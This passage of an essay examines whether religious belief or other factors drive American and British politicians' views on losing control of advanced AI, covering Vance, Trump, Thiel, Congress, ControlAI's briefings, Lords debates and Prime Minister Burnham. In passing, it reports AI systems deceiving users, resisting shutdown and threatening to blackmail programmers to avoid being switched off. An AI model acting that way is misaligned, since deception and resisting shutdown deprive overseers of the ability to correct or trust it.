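Vance also told Air Force Academy graduates in 2026 that "decisions over life and death must be made by humans and not machines", as quoted in Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI*. Leo makes the same claim about moral responsibility. The administration's conduct is somewhat at odds with it. The AI company Anthropic had asked the Pentagon to promise not to use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the government would accept no such limits. *AI Innovation and Human Dignity* (Richardson 2026), a draft paper for the G20 Interfaith Forum, reports that American Catholic ethicists had filed a court brief in March supporting the company's position on weapons. A government can, though, believe that humans must make life-and-death decisions and still refuse to let a supplier set the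 rules.

By September, two months after the break-in at Hugging Face, Vance's language had become much darker. When Bryce Crawford, a Christian podcaster, asked him about the end times, Vance said he would be "not shocked if the Antichrist was walking among us" and that he sensed "some really, really weird spiritual dark energy" around some AI companies. Axios reports two examples: a burial ceremony for a retired AI model, which made him very uncomfortable, and asking AI for marital advice, which he called "kind of satanic".

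In both examples, people treat a machine as though it were a person. A Christian who believes that only humans have souls has good reason to find this disturbing, so Vance's faith probably shapes what he fears about AI. But neither example involves a system that escapes anyone's control, so the interview gives the protection hypothesis little support. His tone changed far more between Paris and this interview than the policy he was defending did.

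### The Action Plan and the fight over state laws

The administration published that policy in July 2025 as *Winning the Race*, its AI Action Plan. Most of it concerns removing regulation, building data centres faster and selling American AI abroad. It also acknowledges that the inner workings of the most advanced systems are poorly understood. It proposes that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, lead research on AI control and interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model). The plan justifies this partly by military need, since commanders can hardly rely on a system whose behaviour they cannot predict. The plan therefore includes research that could help prevent loss of control largely as a way to make AI more useful.

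Republicans in Washington were trying to stop states from regulating AI. *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) recounts two failed attempts by the party's leaders to attach such a ban to bills that Congress had to pass. The Senate rejected the first by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. In December, Trump signed an executive order telling the head of the White House science office and David Sacks, his AI adviser and an investor in the industry, to propose a "minimally burdensome" national framework. The order also created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Toscano and Stone write for the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that campaigns against overriding the states, but these events are not in dispute.

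The dispute matters here because California had passed a law that explicitly addresses loss of control. Since January 2026, the law has required the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, which it defines to include a model evading the control of its developer or user. Because the rule is binding, it belongs on the fourth step of the scale, "acts on it". California adopted it while the federal government was looking for ways to overturn state laws on AI.

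### A president who says the intelligence is real

As a candidate in 2024, Donald Trump told a podcaster that AI was powerful stuff and that some people say it "takes over the human race". By September 2026 he was mocking such warnings. Raw Story, an outlet hostile to him, reported in *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026) that he said robots would not be attacking people any time soon. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, again called for the whole industry to slow down, Trump described safety concerns as a "hoax" and said that a "high IQ" president was the only guardrail the country needed, according to TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"*.

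Trump dismisses the danger of AI but insists that its intelligence is real. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that American government documents would from then on say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *Trump Says He's Changing Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence' on Government Documents* (Novak, 2026) quotes him as saying that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake, but it's not fake". *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026) reports that in the same speech he promised to encourage the technology, rejected global control of it and said that "whoever wins super intelligence wins". He uses the term for AI in general, including systems far below the superintelligence that researchers worry about. Even so, his calm is unlikely to come from a belief that only humans can be intelligent, and the reason he gives for encouraging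 AI is the race to develop it.

Religion did affect the choice of name. Three days before the speech, Trump asked his social media followers to choose a new term from a list that included "Supreme Intelligence". Some religious supporters objected that only God is the supreme intelligence. Raw Story's *Trump scrambles to fix 'supreme' poll as MAGA melts down* (2026) reports that he withdrew the option the next day, although he blamed its poor showing on the Supreme Court. If the believers were the real cause, they changed the word but not the policy, which is very close to the role the interest explanation gives a worldview.

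In November Trump's remarks became harder to reconcile. *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (Previty, 2026) reports that he made that declaration on the 6th. *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) reports that on the 19th, at talks with Xi Jinping, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation. A day later he spoke of "joint guardrails" with China. The title of the article by jacquesthibs quotes another of his remarks about superintelligence, "It may be too super." He may have been joking, or admitting that AI could become too capable to manage. In either case he was reacting to what the technology can do, and the remark contains no claim about what it lacks.

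### The Antichrist as a safety campaigner

The investor Peter Thiel helped launch Vance's political career with about $15 million for his 2022 Senate campaign. Thiel calls himself a Christian, and in autumn 2025 he gave a series of lectures in San Francisco on the Antichrist, the tyrant who in Christian tradition rules the world shortly before its end.

Thiel accepts that nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and AI could each bring civilisation down, but he argues that frightened people will want someone to stop the science behind them. A ban in one country would achieve little while others carried on, so enforcing one would take a world government with power over every laboratory. Its leader could stay in power indefinitely by reminding people of the danger. Thiel connects this with Paul's warning, in the First Letter to the Thessalonians, that destruction comes suddenly when people are saying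 "peace and safety". He concludes that the Antichrist would arrive as an opponent of dangerous technology.

According to Canopy Forum's *AI Regulation and the Risk of Ideological Capture* (2025), the modern figures Thiel had in mind resembled the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Thiel had once helped fund Yudkowsky's work. He later developed his views with his co-author Sam Wolfe in *First Things*, a conservative Christian magazine.

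Thiel's argument does not depend on any claim about what machines lack. He thinks a global tyranny set up to prevent an AI catastrophe would be worse than the catastrophe itself, and an atheist who feared world government could agree. He is right that a ban on dangerous AI would need enforcement across borders. But his step from an international rule to a global tyranny is weak, because treaties have restricted nuclear testing for decades without producing a world state. He also needs to explain why restraint is more likely to lead to tyranny than a lack of restraint, since an unrestrained company or government with the most powerful AI might dominate everyone else.

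Paolo Benanti, the Vatican's adviser on AI, shares Thiel's religion but reaches the opposite conclusion. He argues that machines must never become people's master, and the appeal he helped draft calls for a treaty and an oversight body that can enforce it. Benanti wants this body because he fears a machine that nobody controls, but its authority would be close to the kind that Thiel fears might control everyone.

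Both men can describe what they fear as a false master that takes the place of God. They disagree mainly on the political question of whether people could create an authority strong enough to halt a dangerous AI project and still limit that authority's power. Believing in the soul doesn't answer that question, which may be why two Christians who share the belief can support opposite policies.

The dispute soon included the pope. Clarence-Smith's *The first American pope has emerged as one of the most lucid* describes a private lecture at Cambridge in early 2026 at which Thiel speculated about candidates for the Antichrist and warned of a pope who might align himself with a "woke" president such as the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Vance's podcast interview makes this religious language look even more flexible. Thiel looks for the Antichrist among people who want to restrain AI companies,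 while Vance, his former protégé, senses dark spirits around some of those companies.

### Six legislators

Few members of Congress have said much about machines that match or exceed people. For *What Washington Says About AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one AI model searched for every member's public statements and another scored them. The search found nothing substantial on AI from 151 members. About 20 took AGI seriously, and they came from both parties, although most of those who worried about a risk to humanity were Democrats. The most conservative members were more likely to care only about China. The author checked the quotations in the post but says the scores are noisy.

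The table shows the reasons that six of these members have given, or the concern that dominates their statements.

| Member | Party and state | Religion | Reason or main concern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Josh Hawley, senator | Republican, Missouri | Evangelical Presbyterian | AI threatens working people and serves a rich elite |
| Richard Blumenthal, senator | Democrat, Connecticut | Jewish | AI as clever as people could deceive and manipulate them |
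| Bernie Sanders, senator | Independent, Vermont | Jewish, not observant | Well-informed people fear that humans will lose control |
| Ted Lieu, representative | Democrat, California | Catholic | AI could "destroy the world, literally" |
| Don Beyer, representative | Democrat, Virginia | Episcopalian | The people who offer reassurance don't take the risk seriously |
| Pete Ricketts, senator | Republican, Nebraska | Catholic | America could lose the AI race to China |

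Hawley comes closest to the protection hypothesis. He has said that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist", and Toscano and Stone quote his charge that AI works against "the working man, his liberty and his worth". His case centres on the worth of human beings. Like Leo, he fears the people who own the machines, but he has also addressed loss of control directly, which the encyclical does not. In September 2025 he and Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers to submit their most advanced systems for Department of Energy testing before release, including tests of loss-of-control scenarios.

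Blumenthal came to support the same bill for different reasons. At a Senate hearing in September 2024, he said that AGI was "very far from science fiction", because witnesses had told his committee that it might be one to three years away. He based his argument on what such systems could do, including deceiving people and hiding facts from them. Sanders also relies on expert testimony. He told Gizmodo in July 2025 that very knowledgeable people feared humans would be unable to control AI and that it might control them.

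Lieu has a computer science degree from Stanford, and Beyer was studying for a master's degree in machine learning at 75. Beyer says he has heard the industry's assurances that AGI is far away or that "we can always unplug it", and does not want to be calmed down by people who ignore the risk. Another alarmed Democrat, Bill Foster, is a physicist who programmed neural networks in the 1990s. *What Washington Says About AGI* concludes that those who know the technology fear it. Three people are too few to establish that, especially since all three are Democrats, but their stated reasons do refer to technical training and mostly not to religion. Apart from Hawley, the member for whom religion may matter most is Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator whose statements concentrate on lost jobs and AI's spiritual effects.

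Members of the same faith also disagree. Lieu and Ricketts are both Catholics, but Lieu talks about the destruction of the world and Ricketts talks about losing to China. Blumenthal and Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan are both Jewish Democrats, but Slotkin takes AGI seriously while worrying mainly about China. These are public positions, and a commenter who works in politics warned beneath the post that legislators can express concern about a problem and then vote against every bill that addresses it.

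### What a count of religions can test

Religious affiliation varies so little in Congress that a statistical link between religion and concern about AI would be hard to detect. The Pew Research Center's *Faith on the Hill* counted 461 Christians among the 532 members who took office in January 2025, or 87 per cent, including 295 Protestants and 150 Catholics. Thirty-two members were Jewish, and only three said they had no religion, compared with more than a quarter of American adults.

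Even if religion had no effect, a group of 20 worried members of Congress would include about 17 Christians, as would a group of 20 unworried members. There are so few secular members to compare them with that one changing his or her mind would completely alter the result.

Religious affiliation is also too coarse a measure of what members of Congress believe about machines. Pew records each member's church, but not how much of its teaching the member believes or whether the member thinks a machine could reason, want something or deceive its makers. A proper test would involve asking each legislator what machines lack and, separately, what machines will be able to do. Without such a test, the reasons members volunteer are better evidence than their affiliations. Those reasons are mostly about experts, China and the technology itself.

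### The April round table and three bills

On 16 April 2026 a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee invited executives and academics to discuss AI and American power. The conversation quickly turned to survival, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Dave Min's office. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether the country, in its race for AI, "might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, replied that he did not think AI would kill us but that the government should seriously fund safety research.

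Other members had different concerns. Min, a California Democrat, feared a revolution if Congress did not prepare for AI's effects on ordinary people. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, did not trust Congress to adopt safeguards before "the house is on fire". Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, admired factory automation and asked how districts could attract AI firms.

John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, worried that an AI system might judge a lethal action immoral and stop American forces from taking it. He feared a machine that behaves as if it had a conscience. This is almost the reverse of the religious objection to autonomous weapons, which is that machines must not decide to kill because they have no conscience. To a commander, a system that refuses orders is a small failure of control, whether or not it has real morals.

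The reported remarks contain no reference to God or the soul. Many members were reacting to Anthropic's recent announcement that it was restricting access to its Mythos model because the model seemed able to break into banks and government agencies. This news about capability alarmed both Crane and the Democrats, months before the events at OpenAI.

By early December Congress had three major proposals for regulating the most advanced AI, none of them yet law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that all three would put a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. They would also leave stronger state laws in place.

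The three proposals differ in how much they would demand of companies. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, in its revised form, contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would station government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. It would also allow the government to limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

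The SAFE AI draft is the most relevant to loss of control, because liability for unintended actions covers a system that does something its developer did not want. It would also address the criticism that calling OpenAI's agents "rogue" gave the company an excuse. Trahan is Catholic and Schiff is Jewish, but their bills differ over how much power a regulator should have, and neither bill's main provisions depend on a view of human nature.

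### Religious conservatives and the technology right

Outside Congress, religious groups have organised against parts of the administration's policy. A coalition called Logos and Sofia, which includes the National Association of Evangelicals, urged Senate leaders not to override state laws. Richardson describes a 2025 statement in *First Things*, "A Future for the Family", which called for technology that makes work more dignified and households stronger. Its conservative signatories wanted society to regain control over innovation for the sake of the human body, childhood and the family. *First Things* also published Thiel's Christian case against those who would restrain technology.

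Most of these groups are defending human dignity or divine inspiration rather than human control of advanced AI. The Southern Baptist Convention, the country's largest Protestant denomination, resolved in 2023 that regulation should protect human dignity. Its policy arm had said in 2019 that AI is a tool made by people and must never take the place of human beings, who are made in God's image. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints warns its members that AI cannot replace divine inspiration. These claims concern the nature of humans and machines, and they set no limit on what a machine might do.

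In May 2025, evangelical leaders including Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez sent Trump a letter that addresses loss of control more clearly than any other American religious text covered here. They supported the rapid development of AI tools for practical problems but opposed autonomous machines that nobody could control. The signatories were trying to influence a president whom many evangelicals had supported, so they risked more by writing the letter than his opponents would have. His executive order on state laws seven months later suggests that they had little effect.

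Religious critics may gain more influence from public opinion than from theology. Toscano and Stone showed almost 6,200 Americans statements by public figures without naming the speakers. Sixty per cent agreed with Pope Leo that people who build AI must cultivate moral discernment, while 32 per cent agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen that developing AI is a moral obligation. The comparison slightly favours Leo, because his statement also asks for justice and reverence for life, which few people would reject. Still, the result gives politicians a reason to quote the pope, whatever their own beliefs about the soul.

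When Pope Leo called on developers to use moral discernment, Andreessen replied with a mocking meme, then deleted it after a public backlash, Clarence-Smith reports. His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* argues that any slowing of AI will cause deaths. That is also a moral argument, because it concerns patients who would die if a cure were delayed. His firm invests in AI companies, so his convictions match his financial interests, and outsiders cannot tell which drives his position.

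Isaac Barnes May, a legal scholar at Yale, argues in his Canopy Forum article that belief in AI catastrophe is itself religious. He applies a three-part test that American courts have used since 1979 to judge whether a set of beliefs deals with ultimate questions, offers comprehensive answers and has outward signs such as rituals or clergy. He thinks the rationalist and effective altruist movements, from which many AI safety researchers come, largely pass the first two parts because they discuss the fate of humanity and whether reality is a simulation, and share a body of texts. He admits that the third part is the hardest to satisfy, though he compares their pledges to give away a tenth of their income to tithing. He wants policymakers to treat them as one religious community among many, not as neutral experts.

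May has identified a gap in the usual discussion of worldviews, which considers only people who believe in the soul. Someone who thinks the brain is a physical system that engineers can copy has fewer reasons to doubt that superintelligence is possible. That conviction could raise concern about losing control just as a religious one could. But the origin of a belief doesn't show whether it is true, and many people outside these movements, such as Hinton, share this one. In October 2025, nine months before the break-in at Hugging Face, May also wrote that talk of AI as a villain distracted from present harms.

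### A policy that changed with the party in power

The federal government once ranked higher on the scale than it does now. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered companies to report safety tests of their most powerful models. The order defined dangerous models to include those that could evade human control through deception. This was a binding rule about loss of control, so it reached the fourth step. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

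Biden is a Catholic who attends Mass regularly. Three weeks after he left office, Vice President JD Vance, also a Catholic, spoke in Paris against hand-wringing about safety. Their church's teaching had not changed, but the party in power had, along with its view of regulation and its allies in the technology industry. The interest explanation accounts for this reversal fairly well, but only if interest includes domestic politics, because the country's place in the AI race had not changed nearly as abruptly.

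The federal executive now barely reaches the second step, "names it". The Action Plan's research on control supports that placement, but the president's calling safety concerns a hoax counts against it. If DARPA has spent substantial sums on the research, there is a case for the fourth step, though the plan's interest in dependable military systems weakens that case. A single grade also doesn't suit the United States as a whole, because several legislators describe the risk as grave and California has written it into law.

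## The United Kingdom: what moved lawmakers to take a position

American legislators who fear losing control of AI mostly cite what experts have told them. Politicians' concern may therefore depend more on what they have heard than on what they believe about human beings. If so, lawmakers of different faiths and parties should become similarly concerned once they have the same information. Britain is a good place to look for this effect because a campaign group has briefed lawmakers there one at a time since late 2024 and counted how many then took a public position. Britain also reserves 26 seats in the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber, for Church of England bishops, so clergy debate AI with lay politicians who have access to the same material.

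### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence, reports that it began in Britain with cold outreach to all lawmakers (ControlAI, 2026). According to lgonza, co-author of an assessment of the campaign, about three of its staff did this work, and they started with no parliamentary contacts. By 5 May 2026 they had held more than 160 meetings, and 125 lawmakers had signed the campaign's statement. Ninety-three of the signatories sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. Of the lawmakers who did not already support the campaign when they came to a meeting, about 48.5 per cent signed.

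The statement is milder than the campaign's own position, and lawmakers can sign it without thinking extinction is likely or supporting a ban. It says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security. Signatories also praise specialised AI and ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. Labour made that promise in its election manifesto, so Labour MPs who signed were partly endorsing their own party's policy.

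The early objections were political. Staffers and MPs who saw the draft warned that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". One parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to ask what a single lawmaker could do about such a large problem, and the campaign's staff learned to suggest practical steps earlier in the conversation. Party affected the meetings less than the staff had expected, and less than factors such as a background in computer science, an interest in problems that need many countries to cooperate, or a child working in technology. The campaign has not published anything on what these lawmakers believed about souls or consciousness.

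Many lawmakers were surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives its users or resists shutdown, no engineer has programmed it to do so. This contradicts the claim that a machine can only do what the people responsible for it ordered, but is compatible with the claim that a machine has no mind. A lawmaker could therefore leave the meeting with the same view of human beings but a different view of the risk. The dismissal hypothesis depends on a link between these two views, and exposure may work by breaking it.

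### How much the figures prove

The campaign supplied nearly all these numbers. lgonza belongs to Torchbearer Community, a group that ControlAI staff helped found, and ControlAI commented on a draft of the assessment. The co-authors disclose this and invite criticism, but nobody independent has checked how the campaign counted a meeting or a conversion.

Lawmakers also chose whether to meet. Westminster alone has about 1,400 members, so even if every meeting was with a different person, fewer than one in eight accepted the invitation. Those who did were probably more curious or more worried than their colleagues, so their rate of signing is weak evidence of how the rest would respond. Some lawmakers needed no persuading. If all 160 meetings had been with different people who were not yet supporters, a rate of 48.5 per cent would have produced about 78 signatures. The remaining 47 or so must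 have come from lawmakers who signed by email or before their meeting began.

The assessment compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, including Zero Hour, which won the support of 246 parliamentarians for a climate bill in about five and a half years. ControlAI recruited quickly by comparison, but the assessment cannot show that its briefings changed minds, because it includes no similar group of lawmakers who went without one. Over the same months, concern about AI was growing in the press and in Parliament. In December 2025, for example, the Joint Committee on Human Rights held a session, *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025), with evidence from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who doubts that anyone can control superintelligence. Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative MP who has also signed ControlAI's statement, was one of the members present, and it would be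 hard to say whether ControlAI or Yampolskiy's evidence influenced him more.

ControlAI could have run a much better test with little extra effort by inviting a random half of Parliament first and asking all members the same questions before and after. The difference between the two halves would have measured the effect of an invitation. A question about what machines lack would also have shown whether members who believe humans are unique responded differently from those who don't.

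lgonza counts at least 530 meetings on AI between ministers and the industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. Ministers in that period favoured light regulation, while many backbenchers who met ControlAI asked for more regulation. This fits the exposure explanation, but it fits the interest explanation equally well, since ministers have to answer for economic growth and companies seek out the people who make decisions.

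### Two debates on superintelligence

On 8 January 2026 the Conservative peer Lord Fairfax of Cameron opened a Lords debate by quoting the head of MI5, the domestic security service, on autonomous AI that "may evade human oversight and control". According to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, Fairfax wanted the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent anyone from developing it in Britain and push for an international ban. Three weeks later the Labour peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked for an international moratorium. Both men thanked ControlAI for its support.

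The campaign's influence is fairly easy to see in the speeches. Baroness Cass, an independent, said in the first debate that she could drop some of her quotations because other peers had already used them. Speakers in both debates mentioned a remark by Anthropic's chief executive that people understand perhaps 3 per cent of how AI systems work. Most peers reasoned as Cass did when she said that if AI executives are worried, so is she, though they also had other sources, including a briefing from the House of Lords Library.

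The doubters had also listened to experts. Baroness Bennett, a Green, said there was a great deal of hype about human-level AI and that language models might never reach it without some kind of body. This is a claim about capability, which engineers could test by building robots. In the second debate, most of the disagreement was about whether a moratorium would work (Hansard, 2026). Baroness Neville-Jones thought one highly desirable but impossible in the short term, given President Trump's opposition to regulation. Lord Markham, for the Conservatives, accepted that serious people put the risk at around 10 per cent, but he was more afraid that North Korea or al-Qaeda would build superintelligence while the West held back. None of the three based their objections on souls or consciousness.

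Baroness Lloyd of Effra, the minister who replied, did not take up the moratorium. She said that the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, was tracking capabilities that could help AI evade human control. She also said that Britain's security depended on being competitive in AI. Her argument resembled the one Vice-President Vance made in Paris, though she took the risk more seriously.

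### Bishops and secular peers

The Bishop of Hereford, the only bishop to speak in either debate, supported a moratorium. He cited the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas as saying that the greatest minds are capable of the greatest vices as well as the greatest virtues. The bishop said good decisions need wisdom and love as well as intelligence, and he found it hard to see how an algorithm could capture them. He also mentioned experiments in which AI systems had threatened to blackmail their programmers to avoid being switched off. He concluded that a moratorium is the only safe course until developers can build these virtues into machines and shut the machines down safely.

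The bishop thinks a powerful machine is dangerous because it lacks the qualities that restrain a powerful person, an argument that does not quite fit either the dismissal or the protection hypothesis. Zhong Yan's commentary on *Qiushi*'s website made a similar point without theology. Theology gave the bishop a reason to find the experiments alarming, but he still relied on the same evidence as his secular colleagues Lord Goldsmith and Lord Markham, who both mentioned blackmail by AI.

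Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, argued for the same policy as the bishop in the same debate, but for secular reasons. He cited reviews of expert opinion that put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 5 to 20 per cent, and warned of the power-seeking that instrumental convergence predicts. He called a moratorium and binding international regulation "our only hope". The bishop gave no probability, so the two men's views of the risk can't be compared precisely, but they pressed for the policy with similar urgency.

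The Archbishop of Canterbury, Sarah Mullally, took a different approach when she opened a debate on AI and human relationships on 5 June. She started from the belief that God made people in his image and asked whether AI makes human life more human (Archbishop of Canterbury, 2026). She discussed lost jobs, abusive chatbots, disinformation and the decline of children's reading, but not superintelligence or loss of control. She also said that the human ability to think and create "surpasses the capabilities of AI". A sufficiently capable machine could disprove this claim, and Pope Leo, whom she quoted with approval, does not make it in his account of what machines are. Someone who believes Mullally's claim has less reason to expect AI to escape control, so her speech is the closest British example of the dismissal pattern. But she did not draw that conclusion herself, and her subject was relationships.

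Several lay peers did raise loss of control that day. Lord Knight of Weymouth, a Labour peer, said that AI has no ethics and no self-awareness, then warned almost immediately that superintelligent systems might act outside human control and threaten the species (Hansard, 2026). Baroness Bottomley, a Conservative, recommended Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's recent book on superintelligence to anyone who wanted several sleepless nights. Others were closer to the archbishop's view. Baroness Kidron, an independent, argued that talk of superintelligence could distract people from the power a few companies already hold. Lord Johnson of Lainston, who invests in AI, said he could not understand the "long faces" around him.

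Lord Tarassenko has been an AI researcher for nearly four decades and is also an honorary lay canon of Christ Church Cathedral in Oxford. In the June debate he described a dividing line between committed atheists, such as Geoffrey Hinton and the biologist Richard Dawkins, and religious believers who think silicon cannot reproduce some fundamental aspects of human nature. This line does not separate people who are alarmed about AI from those who are not, though he may be right that it divides opinion on machine consciousness. Hinton and the Bishop of Hereford both fear superintelligence, despite being on opposite sides of the line. Tarassenko is on the bishop's side, yet he opposed a moratorium in January because he thought it unenforceable.

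The Bishop of Oxford paid the most sustained attention to the subject. Church in Parliament's *King's Speech Debate* (2026) records his speech on 19 May, in which he asked the government where the laws on developing superintelligent AI were. Bottomley repeated his question in June. His last speech, in July, appears in the Diocese of Oxford's *Bishop's last speech in House of Lords*. In it he called stability a deeply Christian virtue and wanted governments to slow AI down, but he based his alarm on scenario planning, saying that every example he had read identified "growing existential risk". He also applied the word "existential" to mental health and community, so he may not have meant extinction.

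The bishops also get information from Simon Cross, an AI specialist who briefs all 26 of them on AI governance, according to the Politecnico di Torino. Even so, most of their contributions have been about more immediate dangers. Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Peterborough speaks in debate on effects and risks of AI* (2026) lists other contributions on young people, deepfakes and public confidence in vaccines designed with AI.

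The two bishops who addressed superintelligence sounded about as worried as the more alarmed secular peers, and differed mainly in their reasons. The secular peers disagreed with one another about the size of the risk far more than they disagreed with the bishops. This comparison is based on very few clergy, and such debates attract people who are already concerned. It also relies on what peers said in public, and some who used purely secular arguments may well be devout.

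### An emergency switch and a proposed ban

Some of ControlAI's supporters moved from speeches to legislation. On 18 March 2026 a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, drafted it with advice from ControlAI. As lgonza describes it, the amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened critical infrastructure, national security or human life on a large scale. It would also require a report on the possible causes of such an emergency, including superintelligent AI. The 11 co-sponsors included John McDonnell, from the left of Labour, and Swayne, from the right of the Conservatives.

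A minister could use the power to switch off a system running in Britain, but not one running abroad or one that had already copied itself elsewhere. The definition of an emergency would also cover a cyberattack that people carried out with AI. The Commons had not considered the amendment by early May. When the government promised in November to pass the bill, it said it would add a review of whether the new rules should cover government services, but did not mention a power to shut down AI.

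Sobel later introduced a more ambitious measure, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had written. According to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the bill would make developing superintelligence a crime punishable by large fines or prison, and restrict work that leads towards it. It would also require the government to seek a worldwide ban. The bill defines prohibited systems as those able to damage national security by displacing, subverting or getting around human authorities. This definition depends only on capability, so a court would not have to decide whether the machine had a mind.

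In the Commons, Sobel said superintelligent AI would be "an entity in its own right" and not a tool. In support, he said it could, among other things, improve itself, copy itself and resist being shut down. He also called the technology a threat to sovereignty and told MPs that "we need to take back control", echoing the slogan of the campaign to leave the European Union. The bill has little chance of becoming law, because private members' bills rarely get enough parliamentary time without government support. Its main use is to make other MPs and the government state a position.

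### Burnham's line in the sand

The government's position in early 2026 was cautious. On 26 January it told the Lords that people still debated whether superintelligence was achievable (Hansard, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). A week later, the minister Lord Leong acknowledged that some experts expected AI to exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Hansard, 2026). In April the technology department (DSIT) published *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI* (2026), in which "control" meant Britain's hold over an industry that foreign companies dominate. Chinese officials often use "controllable" in much the same way.

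Shortly before Andy Burnham became prime minister in July, Naughton (2026) wondered in *The six principles of AI* whether Burnham had thought much about AI, and remarked that if so, he had been "keeping it to himself". On 30 November, Burnham told the Liaison Committee, made up of senior MPs who chair other committees, that the world needed to draw a line in the sand. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) gives his central principle as "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He warned that AI that builds its successors without human direction would bring the world to "a dangerous tipping point".

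The only reason Burnham gives for human control in the official text is that "elected governments serving the public" must shape AI's future. This is an idea about democratic authority, and he did not say what a human being is or what machines lack. A company that kept perfect control of its AI and answered to nobody would fail his test, although a human would be in charge. A Catholic, a Marxist and a physicalist could each accept the principle without changing their minds about souls or consciousness. The first of his four guardrails is that AI "does what we want", but the principle leaves open who gets to define a machine's goals, a political question Kidron had asked in June.

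Burnham was much clearer about what had moved him. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he credited the AI Security Institute, conversations with the leading laboratories and talks with other leaders. The institute's directors had just written to him, and in the passages he read out from *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), they said they were highly uncertain but believed AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Burnham also reported that the National Cyber Security Centre had heard of more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

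This is the strongest British evidence for the exposure explanation, because a leader with almost no record on AI changed the government's language and named the information that prompted him to do so. Self-interest may have contributed. Britain was about to take over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, and a country well behind America and China in AI can gain influence by hosting talks and lending its testing expertise. A recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions had also made the subject urgent at home. But neither the G20 presidency nor the cyberattack required him to warn about AI that improves itself.

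Burnham's commitments fall well short of his principle. He promised a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and wants other countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on his guardrails. He asked companies to be open about risks and offered them the institute's help with testing, but announced no law to compel them. The Budget's extra £500 million covers tests of advanced AI, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. The announcement gives no figure for keeping AI under control.

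The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the institute also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. If that is right, nobody yet knows how to guarantee that humans will always retain control. A government that meant "always" literally would have to be willing to stop developing systems it could not verify, and Burnham did not say he was.

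Britain had reached the fourth step of the scale, "acts on it", before Burnham spoke. The institute's alignment project is distributing £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI controllable, a small sum but one aimed directly at the problem. The institute had also warned in December 2025 of a possible "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control", in a passage that Hunt read to the Lords. Burnham brought the prime minister's language closer to what the government's own scientists were already saying, but he did not give Britain a binding rule like California's.

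## Japan, India and Saudi Arabia: national strategies from other traditions

Christian and Marxist thinkers supplied most of the ideas about humans and machines in the states covered so far, and both traditions draw a firm line between people and things. Writers on Japan often claim that its religions blur this line and so make the Japanese less afraid of machines. The governments of India and Saudi Arabia also present their AI policies as products of older traditions. None of the three countries leads the race to build the most capable AI, and all want more of its benefits. If the interest explanation is right, they will talk mostly about growth and access, whatever their religions teach.

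### The animism argument about Japan

In Shinto, Japan's indigenous religion, spirits called *kami* can dwell in mountains, trees and sometimes objects. Several schools of Japanese Buddhism hold that even plants and stones have buddha-nature, the capacity for enlightenment. The roboticist Masahiro Mori extended this idea to machines in *The Buddha in the Robot* (1974). In a 2018 article for *Wired*, "Why Westerners Fear Robots and the Japanese Do Not", the technologist Joi Ito popularised the argument that Judaism and Christianity set people above the rest of creation, while followers of Shinto see spirits in everything and do not think humans particularly special.

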